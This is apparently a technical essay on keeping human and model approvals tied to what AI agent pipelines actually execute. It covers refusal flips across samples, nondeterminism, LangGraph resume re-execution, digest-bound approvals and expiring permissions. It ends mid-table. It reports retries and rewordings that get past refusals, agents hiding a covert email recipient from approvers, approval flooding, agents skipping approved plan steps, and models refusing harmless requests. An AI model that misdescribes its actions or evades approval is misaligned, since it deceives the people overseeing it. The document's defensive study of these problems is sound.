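### How often refusals change

Variation between samples depends mainly on two settings. *Temperature* controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generator, so a different seed normally leads to different picks.

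In *The Instability of Safety* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Larsen tested whether models refuse the same harmful requests every time. Four models responded to 876 requests at four temperatures, with five seeds per temperature, and another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request "flips" if its five responses at one temperature don't all get the same label.

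| Model | Requests that flip at temperature 0 | Requests that flip at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these flips come from the judge. Qwen 2.5's five responses at temperature 0 were identical, character for character, for 154 requests, but the judge gave them mixed labels for 9 of those requests. So at least 9 of that model's 81 flips at temperature 0 are judge noise, and the number is probably higher, because this test can only detect noise where all five texts match. For Llama, the judge gave identical responses mixed labels on 1 request out of 643.

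The flips are spread unevenly across prompts, much as in the example with two kinds of prompt. Of 3,504 request-model pairs, 87% never produced full compliance in 20 samples. For the other 13%, Larsen estimates that a user needs a median of two attempts to get a compliant answer. In a separate analysis of Llama, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. An attacker who repeats a request is therefore running the retry loop from outside the pipeline, and on some prompts will need only a few attempts.

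Larsen also calculated that a single Llama sample matches the majority label of five samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate how reliable a single test is. If the model refuses a request four times and obeys once, the majority label is a refusal, so a tester who sees one of the refusals agrees with the majority but misses that the model sometimes obeys.

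Larsen's models are small and no longer recent. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including Qwen 3.8 27B and three versions of Gemma 4, using a procedure close to a check followed by regeneration. For each prompt that a model refused at temperature 0, they drew ten new samples. At temperature 1, between 3% and 17% of those prompts produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal, depending on the model. At temperature 2, the range was 14.5% to 38%. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the largest model, the figures were 14% and 28%. Some of the prompts were harmless, so not every changed answer is dangerous. But a pipeline that checked the refusal and then sampled again would have released an answer it had not checked.

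### Why temperature 0 doesn't fix the output

The same prompt often gives different texts even when the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

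The cause is rounding in computer arithmetic. A computer evaluates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but evaluates $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and a language model computes a great many long sums. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch. Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics chip, divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the last digits. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer to one user's prompt can depend on how many other people are using it.

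A shift in the last digits matters only when the top two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's choices for prompts run alone and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and all 62 were among the 4% of steps where the two leading scores were closest. Even rare changes matter because every later token builds on the ones before it. On a set of maths problems, 54% of the complete answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

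In the invoice pipeline, the wording of the payment reference may therefore well change from run to run at temperature 0. The amount probably won't, because a model that copies €4,800 from an invoice seldom gives two digits nearly equal probability. Refusals are similar in that the text changes much more often than the decision. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that in its greedy runs on a fixed set of prompts, only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly, while the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

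Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reports an even lower rate for the effect of batching alone. In a study of three small models, automatic scoring flagged 63 changed verdicts. Kadadekar read them all and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, or about 0.16% of the test set. Most of the others were refusals in different words. Across 15 models, automatic scoring found rates from 0% to 2.4%. Larsen's 5% to 12% at temperature 0 comes from a tougher test, with only harmful requests, three possible labels, five chances to differ and no human review of the changes. For a pipeline at temperature 0, the rate of real changes is probably closer to Kadadekar's figure on ordinary prompts and closer to Larsen's on borderline requests.

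### What repeatable output costs

Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The new kernels were slower. A test job on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved one. When Kadadekar reran 55 answers that had changed in earlier tests, 22 changed again with standard kernels and none did with batch-invariant ones.

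The method is now available in the *Batch Invariance* mode of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. The mode is still in beta and supports a list of tested models. It also makes output repeatable at higher temperatures if the user fixes the seed.

In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels still reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. Their alternative keeps the fast kernels and controls the size of the batch. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model writes its answers. This handled 15% to 324% more work than the batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that applies the slower method only to requests that need it, which would suit a pipeline where most of the traffic is chat and a few actions are consequential.

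Tests for repeatability should vary prompt length as well as load. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size did not affect their model's scores for sequences of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, about half the scores shifted in batches of 8 or 16, so a team that tested only at 512 would have missed the problem.

### Right once and right every time

Accuracy tests on the newest models also show a gap between one good sample and consistently good samples. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

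Sixteen chances to fail would lower any score, so the informative part is how far it falls. If failures had been random, the same single-try scores would have led to an average of about 60%. The actual figure is much higher because failures cluster on particular questions, as they did in Broadwater's safety tests, and a question that a model always gets wrong makes it fail only one group. Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A single check can find the first kind of question but will often miss the second.

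Small differences between models also grow. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every try had to be right. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models should do better on ordinary work. Still, a team that uses single-try scores to compare two models for an unattended pipeline could easily underestimate the difference.

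### Why the whole input has to match

GPT-6.2 Astra did best in that study. It answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so repeating a question rarely changed the result. But its score across all four variants was 92.4%, so it could answer a question correctly every time and still fail on a slightly different version of it.

Among the twelve best models, failure on one question was only weakly related to failure on its variants. When one of these models failed any of the four questions in a group, it failed only one in 61% to 85% of cases. Refusals can be just as inconsistent. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that for some types of request, such as writing a ransom note for malware, small changes that preserved the meaning altered more than 20% of refusals by GPT-4-series models. For requests to write the malware itself, no rewording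 got past the refusal.

Deterministic software guarantees the same output only for the same input, which includes more than the prompt. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee requires the same prompt, seed, model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among chips. A company that uses a model through a provider's service can control the prompt and perhaps some of the settings, but it usually can't see the hardware or choose the software version.

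The prompt is the hardest part to keep constant in an agent because it includes the whole context. In the invoice pipeline, the model call that generates the tool call has different instructions from the call that wrote the draft, and its prompt also includes any emails that have arrived since. Even a deterministic model can therefore produce a different output. A timestamp in the instructions is enough to change the input.

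If everything about the two calls is identical, the second returns the text that the check passed, so the pipeline could have used that text without calling the model again. Determinism is more useful for investigators reproducing an output from a log and for testing, where it ensures that a changed result has some cause other than the server's load. It doesn't make an output safer, because a model that answers a particular prompt badly will do so every time it gets that prompt.

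## Pipelines that generate again after the check

The invoice pipeline's designer deliberately added a second model call after the approval. In other pipelines, the second call is often an unplanned result of how the surrounding software pauses, retries or reformats.

### A pause that starts the step over

LangGraph is a widely used framework in which a developer writes an agent as a graph of steps, called nodes. Each node is an ordinary function that reads a shared state and returns changes to it, and LangGraph saves the state when the node finishes. To get a person's approval, a node calls interrupt(), which stops the run and hands a value to the application to display. The obvious way to write an invoice step is this:

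```
def pay_invoice(state):
    order = write_order(state["invoice"])   # calls the model
    answer = interrupt(order)               # shows the order, waits
    if answer == "approve":
        send_payment(order)
```

It can go wrong as follows:

1. The model writes draft 1, an order for €4,800.
2. interrupt() passes draft 1 to the employee's screen and stops the function by raising an exception. The variable "order" is lost, because the node never finished.
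3. The employee approves, and the application resumes the run with the answer "approve".
4. LangGraph starts pay_invoice again from its first line. The model writes draft 2, which might be for €48,000.
5. The function reaches interrupt() again. This time interrupt() doesn't pause. It returns "approve", whatever draft 2 contains.
6. send_payment() sends draft 2.

LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, documents the restart. Programmers still fail to expect it, probably because the code looks like a call to Python's input(), which waits and then continues from the same line. An older LangChain page, *add human in the loop*, warns against this comparison.

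LangGraph also matches answers to questions by position alone. Suppose a node requests special approval only if an order exceeds €10,000, and then requests confirmation that the supplier is correct. Draft 1 is below that limit, so the employee sees only the supplier question and answers "yes". If draft 2 is for €48,000, the special approval question comes first and receives that "yes". LangChain tells developers not to skip or reorder interrupt() calls for this reason.

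Its rule about side effects is easier to misread. Anything before the pause that changes the outside world should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. A model call changes nothing outside the program, so a developer can follow this rule and still execute an unapproved draft, generated when the call runs again. The call may also be in a different graph from the pause, because if a node calls a smaller graph that contains the pause, the outer node restarts from its beginning too.

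Users have run into this. In *LangGraph HITL*, the developer anton traces a demonstration agent that compares two footballers' scores and recommends a bet. After the user approves a bet on Messi, the node fetches new scores and records Ronaldo as the confirmed choice. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, on LangChain's forum, Anthony describes nodes whose work was supposed to run exactly once so that a person could verify it. The reply was that re-running is "the contract" and that a node has no supported way to detect whether it is resuming.

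Other agent frameworks have problems similar to LangGraph's. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected user reports of repeated or leftover tool effects from 12 frameworks, including one that Claude Code ran a tool again after the user had approved it. In Strands Agents, the tool or hook that paused also runs again when the agent resumes. But according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), CrewAI doesn't repeat tasks that its checkpoint records as complete. Because frameworks differ, an engineer has to look up what each one saves.

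A duplicate in the log may have another cause, though. In *Twice execution of agent when using the interrupt*, a user got two model answers each time the graph resumed, although the paused node was safe to repeat. The graph had two routes back to the model, and LangGraph followed both.

### Saving the draft before the pause

The remedy is to let the node that writes the draft finish before another node asks for approval:

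```
def draft(state):
    return {"order": write_order(state["invoice"])}

def approve(state):
    return {"answer": interrupt(state["order"])}

def pay(state):
    if state["answer"] == "approve":
        send_payment(state["order"])
```

When the run resumes, only "approve" restarts. It and the payment step both read the same order from the saved state. Many agents already have roughly this layout, with the model in one node and the tools in another, so the tool call is saved before a tool pauses for approval.

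Developers who find three nodes excessive have other options, but these are easier to get wrong. LangGraph lets a developer mark a function as a task, then saves the task's result and restores it when the node restarts. This worked on anton's machine. On LangGraph's API server, the task ran again without an error message, because the server supplies its storage only at run time and the task looked for storage fixed earlier. Finding the cause took three days. A reply to ustulation in *Re-execute / restart from a specific task in a functional API* explains that the Functional API, LangGraph's alternative to graphs, also replays a program from the top and restores finished tasks.

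The forum reply to Anthony also suggests writing a marker into the state and skipping the work on the second pass. A marker that the paused node tries to return would be lost along with the draft, so an earlier node or an outside database has to store it. The draft has to be stored too, or the program will have nothing to send when it skips the work.

A quick test for all of these is to print a line just before the model call, run the pipeline to the pause, resume it and count the lines. If there are two, the model wrote a second draft. The test has to run on the production server, since anton's local version passed.

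### Plans approved in prose

Many agents show the user a written plan, wait for approval, and then generate each action with a new model call. The approved plan stays in the context, but nothing makes the later calls follow it.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow their own plans. Three models wrote plans for tasks on four benchmarks and then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the actions included every step of the plan, in order. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of runs passed this check on three of the benchmarks, and 42% to 68% passed on the fourth, WebArena. Agents followed long plans least often. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer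 ones.

These numbers are rough because the program agreed with human judges only moderately, though about as well as the judges agreed with each other. The program was also more lenient than an approver would want, because it allowed extra actions between the planned steps. An agent that carried out the whole plan and also deleted a folder would count as faithful.

Agents may skip the steps that made a plan look safe. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a coding agent instructed to find a bug, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code and validate the patch. Compliance varied considerably over 21,120 runs with four models and several versions of this plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug. In one run, another model read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without testing before or after, and the patch didn't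 work. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations but didn't force the agent to follow it.

Software can enforce the order of the steps by handing them to the model one at a time. Oota and colleagues built four executors that do this. The "sequential" one revises the remaining plan after each step, so by the end it may be following a plan that nobody approved. The "predefined" one keeps the original plan. On three benchmarks, it solved at least as many tasks with every model as an agent that only had the plan in its context. On WebArena it did worse than that agent with two of the three models, and on ALFWorld an executor that split tasks into subgoals beat it by a wide margin with two of the three.

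Even if the pipeline runs the approved steps in strict order, the details of each step are still open. If the approved step is "pay the printing firm", a later model call still fills in the amount and the account. To close this gap, either the person has to approve the finished tool calls, or the pipeline has to check each one when the model writes it.

### Retries and fallbacks

A retry can resend the same request or ask the model for another one, and software often uses one setting for both. Suppose the payment service rejects "4,800" because it doesn't accept commas. If the software returns the error to the model and asks for a corrected call, the model writes the whole order again, including the supplier number. Ordinary code could have removed the comma without the model. If only the model can repair the call, the new version has to go back through the check.

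A retry loop creates a gap if it repeats the model call and the payment but not the check, because the second attempt is then unchecked. If the check is also inside the loop, every new draft is checked. LangGraph's automatic retries rerun the whole node, so a node that both writes and sends an order has this gap even without a pause.

Timeouts cause a similar problem. LangGraph saves state only between steps, so a node cancelled midway starts over on the next attempt, according to a reply in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*. Text already streamed to the user may be missing from the saved state, and the new attempt can produce different text.

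A request may also time out after the payment has gone through. Banks and payment services guard against paying twice by giving each request a reference number and ignoring repeats. This protection fails if the model makes up a new number for the retry. Zheng and colleagues connected Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank that rejected duplicate numbers. They then restored the agent to a point just before a transfer it had already made. The agent paid again under a new number in all 10 trials, but in none of the 10 trials without a restore. Ordinary software should therefore create one number for each approved order and save it with the request before the first attempt. After a timeout, the software resends the saved request with the same number, without calling the model.

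Some pipelines switch to a second model when the first is overloaded. This creates no gap if it happens before the check, because the check then covers the second model's output. If the switch happens after the check, for instance in the call that formats the payment, both the output and the model differ from what the check covered.

### Changes to the text after the check

A pipeline can also alter a checked output without replacing it. For example, a length limit might cut the last sentence from an answer about a medicine, and that sentence might have contained the maximum dose. Translation is riskier because it usually requires another model call, which produces a new sample, possibly in a language the check handles less well.

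The person who approves a request can also change it. LangChain describes a pattern in which a human reviewer edits the content while resuming the run, and its example form has an approval switch, a note and an amount. A developer can require the amount to be a number, but that won't show whether it matches the invoice. If the reviewer mistakenly changes €4,800 to €8,400, the reviewer model's verdict still applies only to the €4,800 order. LangChain is stricter about approvals handled in an outside system, where a changed request needs a new job and the answer that resumes the run must not rewrite the old one. Other pipelines would benefit from the same rule.

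A pipeline can close most of these gaps by making its changes before the check and checking the output again after any later change. A fixed change made by simple code, such as adding a letterhead, can reasonably come after the check without a recheck once somebody has tested that code.

### Terraform's saved plan

Infrastructure engineers have had a working version of "execute the saved copy" for years. Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, networks and databases to match a written configuration. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* sets out the workflow:

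```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

Terraform's first command, `terraform plan`, works out the changes and saves them in a file. A person reviews the plan, and the second command, `terraform apply`, carries it out. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that the file holds the configuration, the input variables, the earlier state and the software versions, and that Terraform makes only the changes listed in the file, even if it runs later or on another machine. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* adds that the second command accepts no new planning options, because the saved plan already includes the results of the options chosen earlier.

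Terraform also refuses to apply a stale plan. It keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages and raises the record's serial number with each new version. The plan file stores the serial number it was based on and an identifier for the series. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, both must exactly match the latest record when someone applies the plan. This is stricter than necessary because unrelated changes also raise the number, but a needless refusal only means that someone has to create and review another plan. HCP Terraform, the hosted service, automatically discards a saved plan if the record changes before anyone confirms the plan. HashiCorp documents this behavior for version 1.6.0 and later of the command-line tool.

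Applying a plan changes the record too. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user reports that a plan became stale while Terraform was applying it, and stayed stale after the run had apparently failed. After a partial failure, Terraform has to compute a new plan from what now exists. This is inconvenient, but it prevents the accident in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where an agent repeated work it had already done.

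The saved plan has limits that an agent pipeline would share. Terraform compares only its own records, so if someone resizes a server by hand in the cloud provider's console, the serial number stays the same and the plan still looks current. Some values, such as the identifier of a server that doesn't exist yet, appear in the plan only as "known after apply", so the reviewer approves them without seeing them. HashiCorp also warns that Terraform can't tell whether the credentials used to apply a plan reach the same resources as those used to make it. If several plans are waiting, the pipeline must make sure it applies the one the reviewer read and not a later one. HashiCorp recommends allowing only one plan at a time, but digests and single-use approvals can also prevent this mix-up.

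Terraform can also reproduce the LangGraph flaw. If a pipeline runs "terraform plan", shows the result to a person and then runs "terraform apply -auto-approve" without naming a saved plan file, Terraform makes a second plan and applies it immediately. Without "-auto-approve", Terraform asks for approval of the second plan before applying it, which is safe. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* calls an unsaved plan "speculative" and advises users to always check the final plan before applying it.

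Regeneration is also acceptable in an agent if the second output gets its own check before use. An agent that books a trip can't write its last tool call until it sees which flights are available, so the pipeline can't save a complete list of calls in advance. The user can still approve a prose plan at the start to catch a bad idea early, as long as the pipeline checks each booking after the model writes it.

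## Tying an approval to the exact action and its effects

Terraform's plan file ties a review to a fixed list of changes. A tool call can get similar protection from a *binding*, a mechanism that limits a check's verdict to exactly what was checked. To use one, the invoice pipeline has to change so that the model writes the final tool call before the employee approves it, because a binding can't tie an approval to a call that doesn't exist yet.

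### Binding a payment

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference system called Agent Step-Up (ASU), in which a gateway on a separate machine stands between the agent and outside services. The agent can ask the gateway for a payment but has no credentials for making one itself. For the printing firm's invoice, the steps would be:

1. The gateway puts the tool call in *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing it. "4800", "4,800.00" and "€4,800" all become the same value, and the fields always come in the same order.
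2. It computes a digest of that form with a standard function for which nobody knows how to find two inputs that share a digest.
3. It builds the approval screen from the canonical form, not from the agent's description of what it is about to do.
4. The employee approves on a phone, which signs the digest together with a one-time number. The approval also has an expiry time, after which the gateway refuses it.
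5. When the agent asks the gateway to go ahead, the gateway confirms that the approval is current and unused. If the agent sends the call again, the gateway compares its digest with the approved one.
6. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the call that it stored at the start.

The canonical form might look like this:

```
{"account":"A-5512","amount_cents":480000,"currency":"EUR","supplier":3107,"tool":"pay"}
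```

Suppose the employee approves €4,800 and the agent then submits the call with €48,000, because the model regenerated the call or someone has taken over the agent. The new amount gives a different digest, so the gateway returns an error and pays nothing. If the agent sends only the approval's reference number, the gateway pays €4,800 from its own copy. Executing the stored copy is enough to prevent the wrong payment, but comparing digests also lets the operator detect that something rewrote the call.

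Because a digest covers only the data that go into it, the form above includes the bank account as well as the supplier number. For files, ASU similarly converts each path to its full form and, where it can, follows any link to the file behind it. It also records the user, the session and the agent. A cautious team would add the version of the tool's definition, which can change after the approval. ASU rejects any call with an argument that the tool's specification doesn't list, since a digest of an unknown field would show that someone had approved it but not that anyone understood it.

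Every program that computes the digest has to use the same canonical form. Kodathala and colleagues tested Microsoft's published design for agent approvals and found that three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in a verifier written in another programming language. Such a mismatch blocks a legitimate action rather than letting a changed one through. Writing amounts as whole cents avoids the problem.

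An unsigned digest doesn't protect against someone who can replace both the stored call and the stored digest, since they can make the two match. ASU therefore has the phone sign the digest and keeps its records where the agent can't reach them. In the payload tests described earlier, Google's Agent Development Kit was the only system where a successful attack required write access to the stored session.

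In simulations, an approval tied only to a run or a session failed every time an attacker changed the arguments, reused the approval or swapped a linked file afterwards. None of these attacks worked against ASU. That follows from the design, as Kodathala and colleagues say themselves, so their payload tests on existing frameworks are more informative. The four approval mechanisms that let an altered call through failed in three ways:

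- LangGraph and Agno execute whatever arguments the saved state contains when the run resumes. This is a gap even if the node doesn't call the model again.
- Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies.
- In CrewAI, one piece of add-on code can change the arguments after another has approved them.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, which passed the tests, ties each call's identifier to one canonical version of its arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. The tests cover each framework's default behavior. A team can close several of these gaps by storing approvals properly and resuming runs only from a trusted service.

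### Precedents in payments and operating systems

The European Commission's 2018 standards, as Kodathala and colleagues summarise them, require banks to link the code that a payer enters for a remote payment to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. A code for paying €4,800 to the printing firm therefore can't be used to pay the firm €48,000 or to pay anyone else.

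Amount and payee cover most of what can go wrong with a bank transfer, but other tool calls can do harm in more ways. An email can do damage through its text, an attachment or an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested an approval screen that showed only payee and amount, although the gateway still bound every argument. With a simulated approver, 20% of the injected actions got through, compared with 6% when the screen showed the whole call. The approver's error rates were assumed, so the difference between the two figures matters more than their exact values.

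The other precedent concerns security monitors that intercept system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A monitor can inspect a call's arguments and decide whether to let it through. But an argument such as a file path often sits in the program's own memory, and the call contains only its address. The monitor reads the path from there and approves it, and then the kernel reads the same memory again. Between the two reads, another part of the program can change the path. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) demonstrated flaws of this type in three monitors. An attacker could use these flaws to gain extra privileges or to keep an action out of the audit record.

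The remedy is to copy the arguments once into memory that the program can't change, check the copy, and have the kernel use that same copy. Copying doesn't help if the monitor checks the copy but the kernel reads the original. An agent gateway has the same flaw if it approves a tool call and then leaves the agent to send it, because the agent could send a different call.

### What the approver sees

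Binding an approval to an exact action does not correct a bad decision. If the approval screen shows the agent's own description of the action, the approver may agree to a description that leaves out the harmful part, and the digest then ties the approval to an action the approver never understood.

Kodathala and colleagues tested this with an agent that was supposed to email a report to the user's boss. The agent also added a hidden copy to another address and left this out of its description. The researchers gave the request to 15 language models acting as approvers, a role that models already have in some deployed agents. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the canonical call, with both recipients in the title.

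The full test had 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Models from nine vendors caught 30% of the harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. With the card, they did worst, at 88%, when the substituted value was plausible. An approver who sees a payment to a supplier with a plausible name may be unable to tell that it's the wrong supplier.

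The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The card displayed the message texts, which were placeholders such as "report placeholder", and the description didn't. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the models gave the placeholder as the reason. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw doesn't explain the improvement in catching harmful requests, because the catch rate with the card would still be 92% even if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss. Results varied a lot between models. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna Pro both caught every harmful request from the card, but Gemini 4 Argon refused no harmless requests, while GPT-6 Luna Pro refused 39% of them.

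No people took part, so these results don't show how often a human approver would notice the extra recipient. A simulation suggests one way people might do worse than models. When the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks succeeded if the approver saw the agent's description, and 3% succeeded if the approver saw the card and compared it with the task. The card also included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. When the simulated approver believed that explanation, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the card. Removing the box cut this to 5%. The box had almost no effect on the language models, but a team with human approvers has good reason to hide it or leave it out.

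The rest of the approval card can also mislead the user. Google's Agent Payments Protocol signs an identifier for each payee, but its sample screen shows a name that the merchant chose, so two payees can look the same. The Model Context Protocol lets the server write the message in the form that asks the user a question. In one test, two payments of different amounts to different accounts produced identical requests. ASU's card puts every recipient in the title, makes invisible characters visible, and keeps field names chosen by the agent separate from its own labels.

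Kodathala and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Tamarin proved that the approver had agreed to every action before it was executed, under three assumptions: the approver decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, nobody else can register the user's first device, and the web page shows the same action that the phone signs. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The third is needed because a phone's built-in signing system doesn't display what it signs, so the user depends on the page.

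Agents can still get around these protections by sending many approval requests. In the seven frameworks where this could be measured, nothing limited the number of pending approvals, and in five of them a single model turn produced 20. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks out an agent after three refusals. Even with these limits, floods of requests succeeded against a simulated approver between 45% and 60% of the time, compared with 100% without limits. Each request gives the approver another chance to make a mistake, and binding the approval to an exact action can't reduce that chance.

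### Using an approval once

An approval for one payment must not authorize a second. Many frameworks keep the record of used approvals in the same saved state as the rest of the run. Kodathala and colleagues found five frameworks in which restoring an earlier state made a used approval valid again, so the action ran twice. Zheng and colleagues observed a related problem when the restored agent in their experiment repeated a bank transfer. The record of used approvals therefore has to be stored somewhere that a restore doesn't change.

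The order in which the gateway sends a payment and records the approval as used also matters, because the gateway may crash between the two steps. If it sends the payment first, the approval still looks unused after the crash, and the gateway may pay again when it restarts. If it records the use first, a crash may mean that it never paid, but it won't pay twice.

*HGC* (Majid, 2026) uses the second order. A Host Governance Contract (HGC) is a set of rules for an organisation that wants to switch between agent providers without losing control of what its agents may do. The organisation's own system, the host, keeps the approvals and the history, while the agent only proposes actions. An approved action gets a *dispatch right*, permission to send that exact request at most once. Immediately before sending, the host checks again that the authority and the approval are still valid and that nothing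 has put the action on hold. It then permanently uses up the right and sends the request.

In Majid's example, a manager approves an order and the agent then changes the delivery address, which creates a new version that needs a new decision. If the order refers to an attachment that someone can edit, the host must either freeze the attachment's content at approval or check it again before sending.

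After the manager approves the new version, the host sends it, but the connection fails before a reply arrives. The supplier may or may not have the order, so the host records the outcome as unknown and blocks other actions that might duplicate it. Meanwhile, the company switches to another provider's agent, which proposes the same purchase under a new reference number. A check for repeated reference numbers would let this through, but the block stops it. Once a query to the purchasing system finds the original order, the host discards the second one.

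By default, the hold covers every controlled action in the same run, so one lost reply can stop unrelated work until someone finds out what happened. The rules also can't guarantee that an action happens exactly once, because an outside service may process a single request twice. Majid proposes 13 tests for systems that claim to follow the rules but reports no implementation or measurements, so it is unknown how often such holds would disrupt work.

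### Permissions that outlast their purpose

Approving every call soon becomes tiresome, so many systems offer a standing permission instead. In ASU, the approver can tick "allow similar". This permission fixes every argument, including the recipient, except the amount, which has a cap, and free text, which has a length limit. It also has a maximum number of uses. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, a reasonably attentive approver missed a changed recipient 20% of the time without this option and never with it, because the gateway did the comparing. But for an approver who sometimes approved without reading, attacks rose from 30% to 70% with the option, because one careless approval also covered later payments.

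An expiry time limits how long such a permission lasts, but whoever sets it has to guess how long the work will take. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, ties permissions to the work itself. The system, PORTICO, controls which tools and files a coding agent can use at each point in a task. In one example, the agent has to add a time-out setting to one file and carry the change into a second file:

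1. At the start, PORTICO lets the agent edit the first file and run its tests. It has no access to the second.
2. The agent requests access to the second file. A written contract for the task allows this, so PORTICO issues references, called handles, through which the agent can read and edit the file.
3. The agent makes its edit and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent may still remember the file's name, but it can't edit the file without a new permission.

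The event that ends a permission has to come from a trusted source. PORTICO accepts the results of tests it started itself, but ignores a message from the model saying that a subtask is complete.

To test the effect of cancelling permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never took them back. Both did equally well until the subtask ended. Afterwards, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to use the old permission, and the other version allowed all 10. In a second test, PORTICO allowed no forbidden writes, and the other version allowed six out of six. These results confirm that cancellation works, but that was nearly guaranteed because the other version never cancelled anything. They don't measure how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission if left alone.

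A further comparison suggests that hiding expired permissions from the model, as well as refusing requests that rely on them, reduces wasted steps. The model made 84 forbidden requests over four tasks when the interface kept showing it a wide range of possible actions, compared with 67 when PORTICO showed only what was currently allowed. Neither version carried out any of these requests, but each refused request wastes a step.

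PORTICO depends on the contract that someone writes for each task, so it allows access to the wrong file if the contract does. If tools run in parallel, the software also has to check the handle immediately before each effect. Otherwise, a call that started before the cancellation may finish afterward.

### When the approved command does something else

All of these mechanisms compare descriptions of an action. Two identical commands can still have different effects, because much of what a command does depends on the state of the machine it runs on. Write $c$ for the command, $\sigma$ for that state and $E(c,\sigma)$ for everything that changes when the command runs. A digest of the command fixes $c$ but not $\sigma$, so $E(c,\sigma)$ can still vary.

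Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested this in Claude Code without any attacker. In one experiment, the agent had permission to run exactly one command in a code repository:

```
git commit -m "wip"
```

The command saves changes to the project's history, normally only the changes that someone has selected. But this repository had a hook, a script that git runs automatically before each commit, and the hook selected every changed file, including a file of scratch notes unrelated to the task. The commit included the notes in 9 of 20 runs, or 45% (95% interval 26% to 66%).

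In 10 of the other 11 runs, the agent tried a narrower command that named only the file it had worked on, and Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match the permission. In the last run, the agent didn't try to commit. So every commit that went through included the notes, and the 45% is the share of runs in which the agent used the approved wording. Strict matching of the command text blocked the more careful command and allowed the one that included an extra file.

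Wang tested six kinds of mismatch between a permission and what happened, with 19 or 20 valid runs per test. Wang then designed an Approval Token, which ties a permission to the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, permitted range of commands and an expiry time. Wang replayed the recorded tool calls through it to see which failures it would have stopped.

| What went beyond the permission | Failures without the token | Failures with the token |
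|---|---|---|
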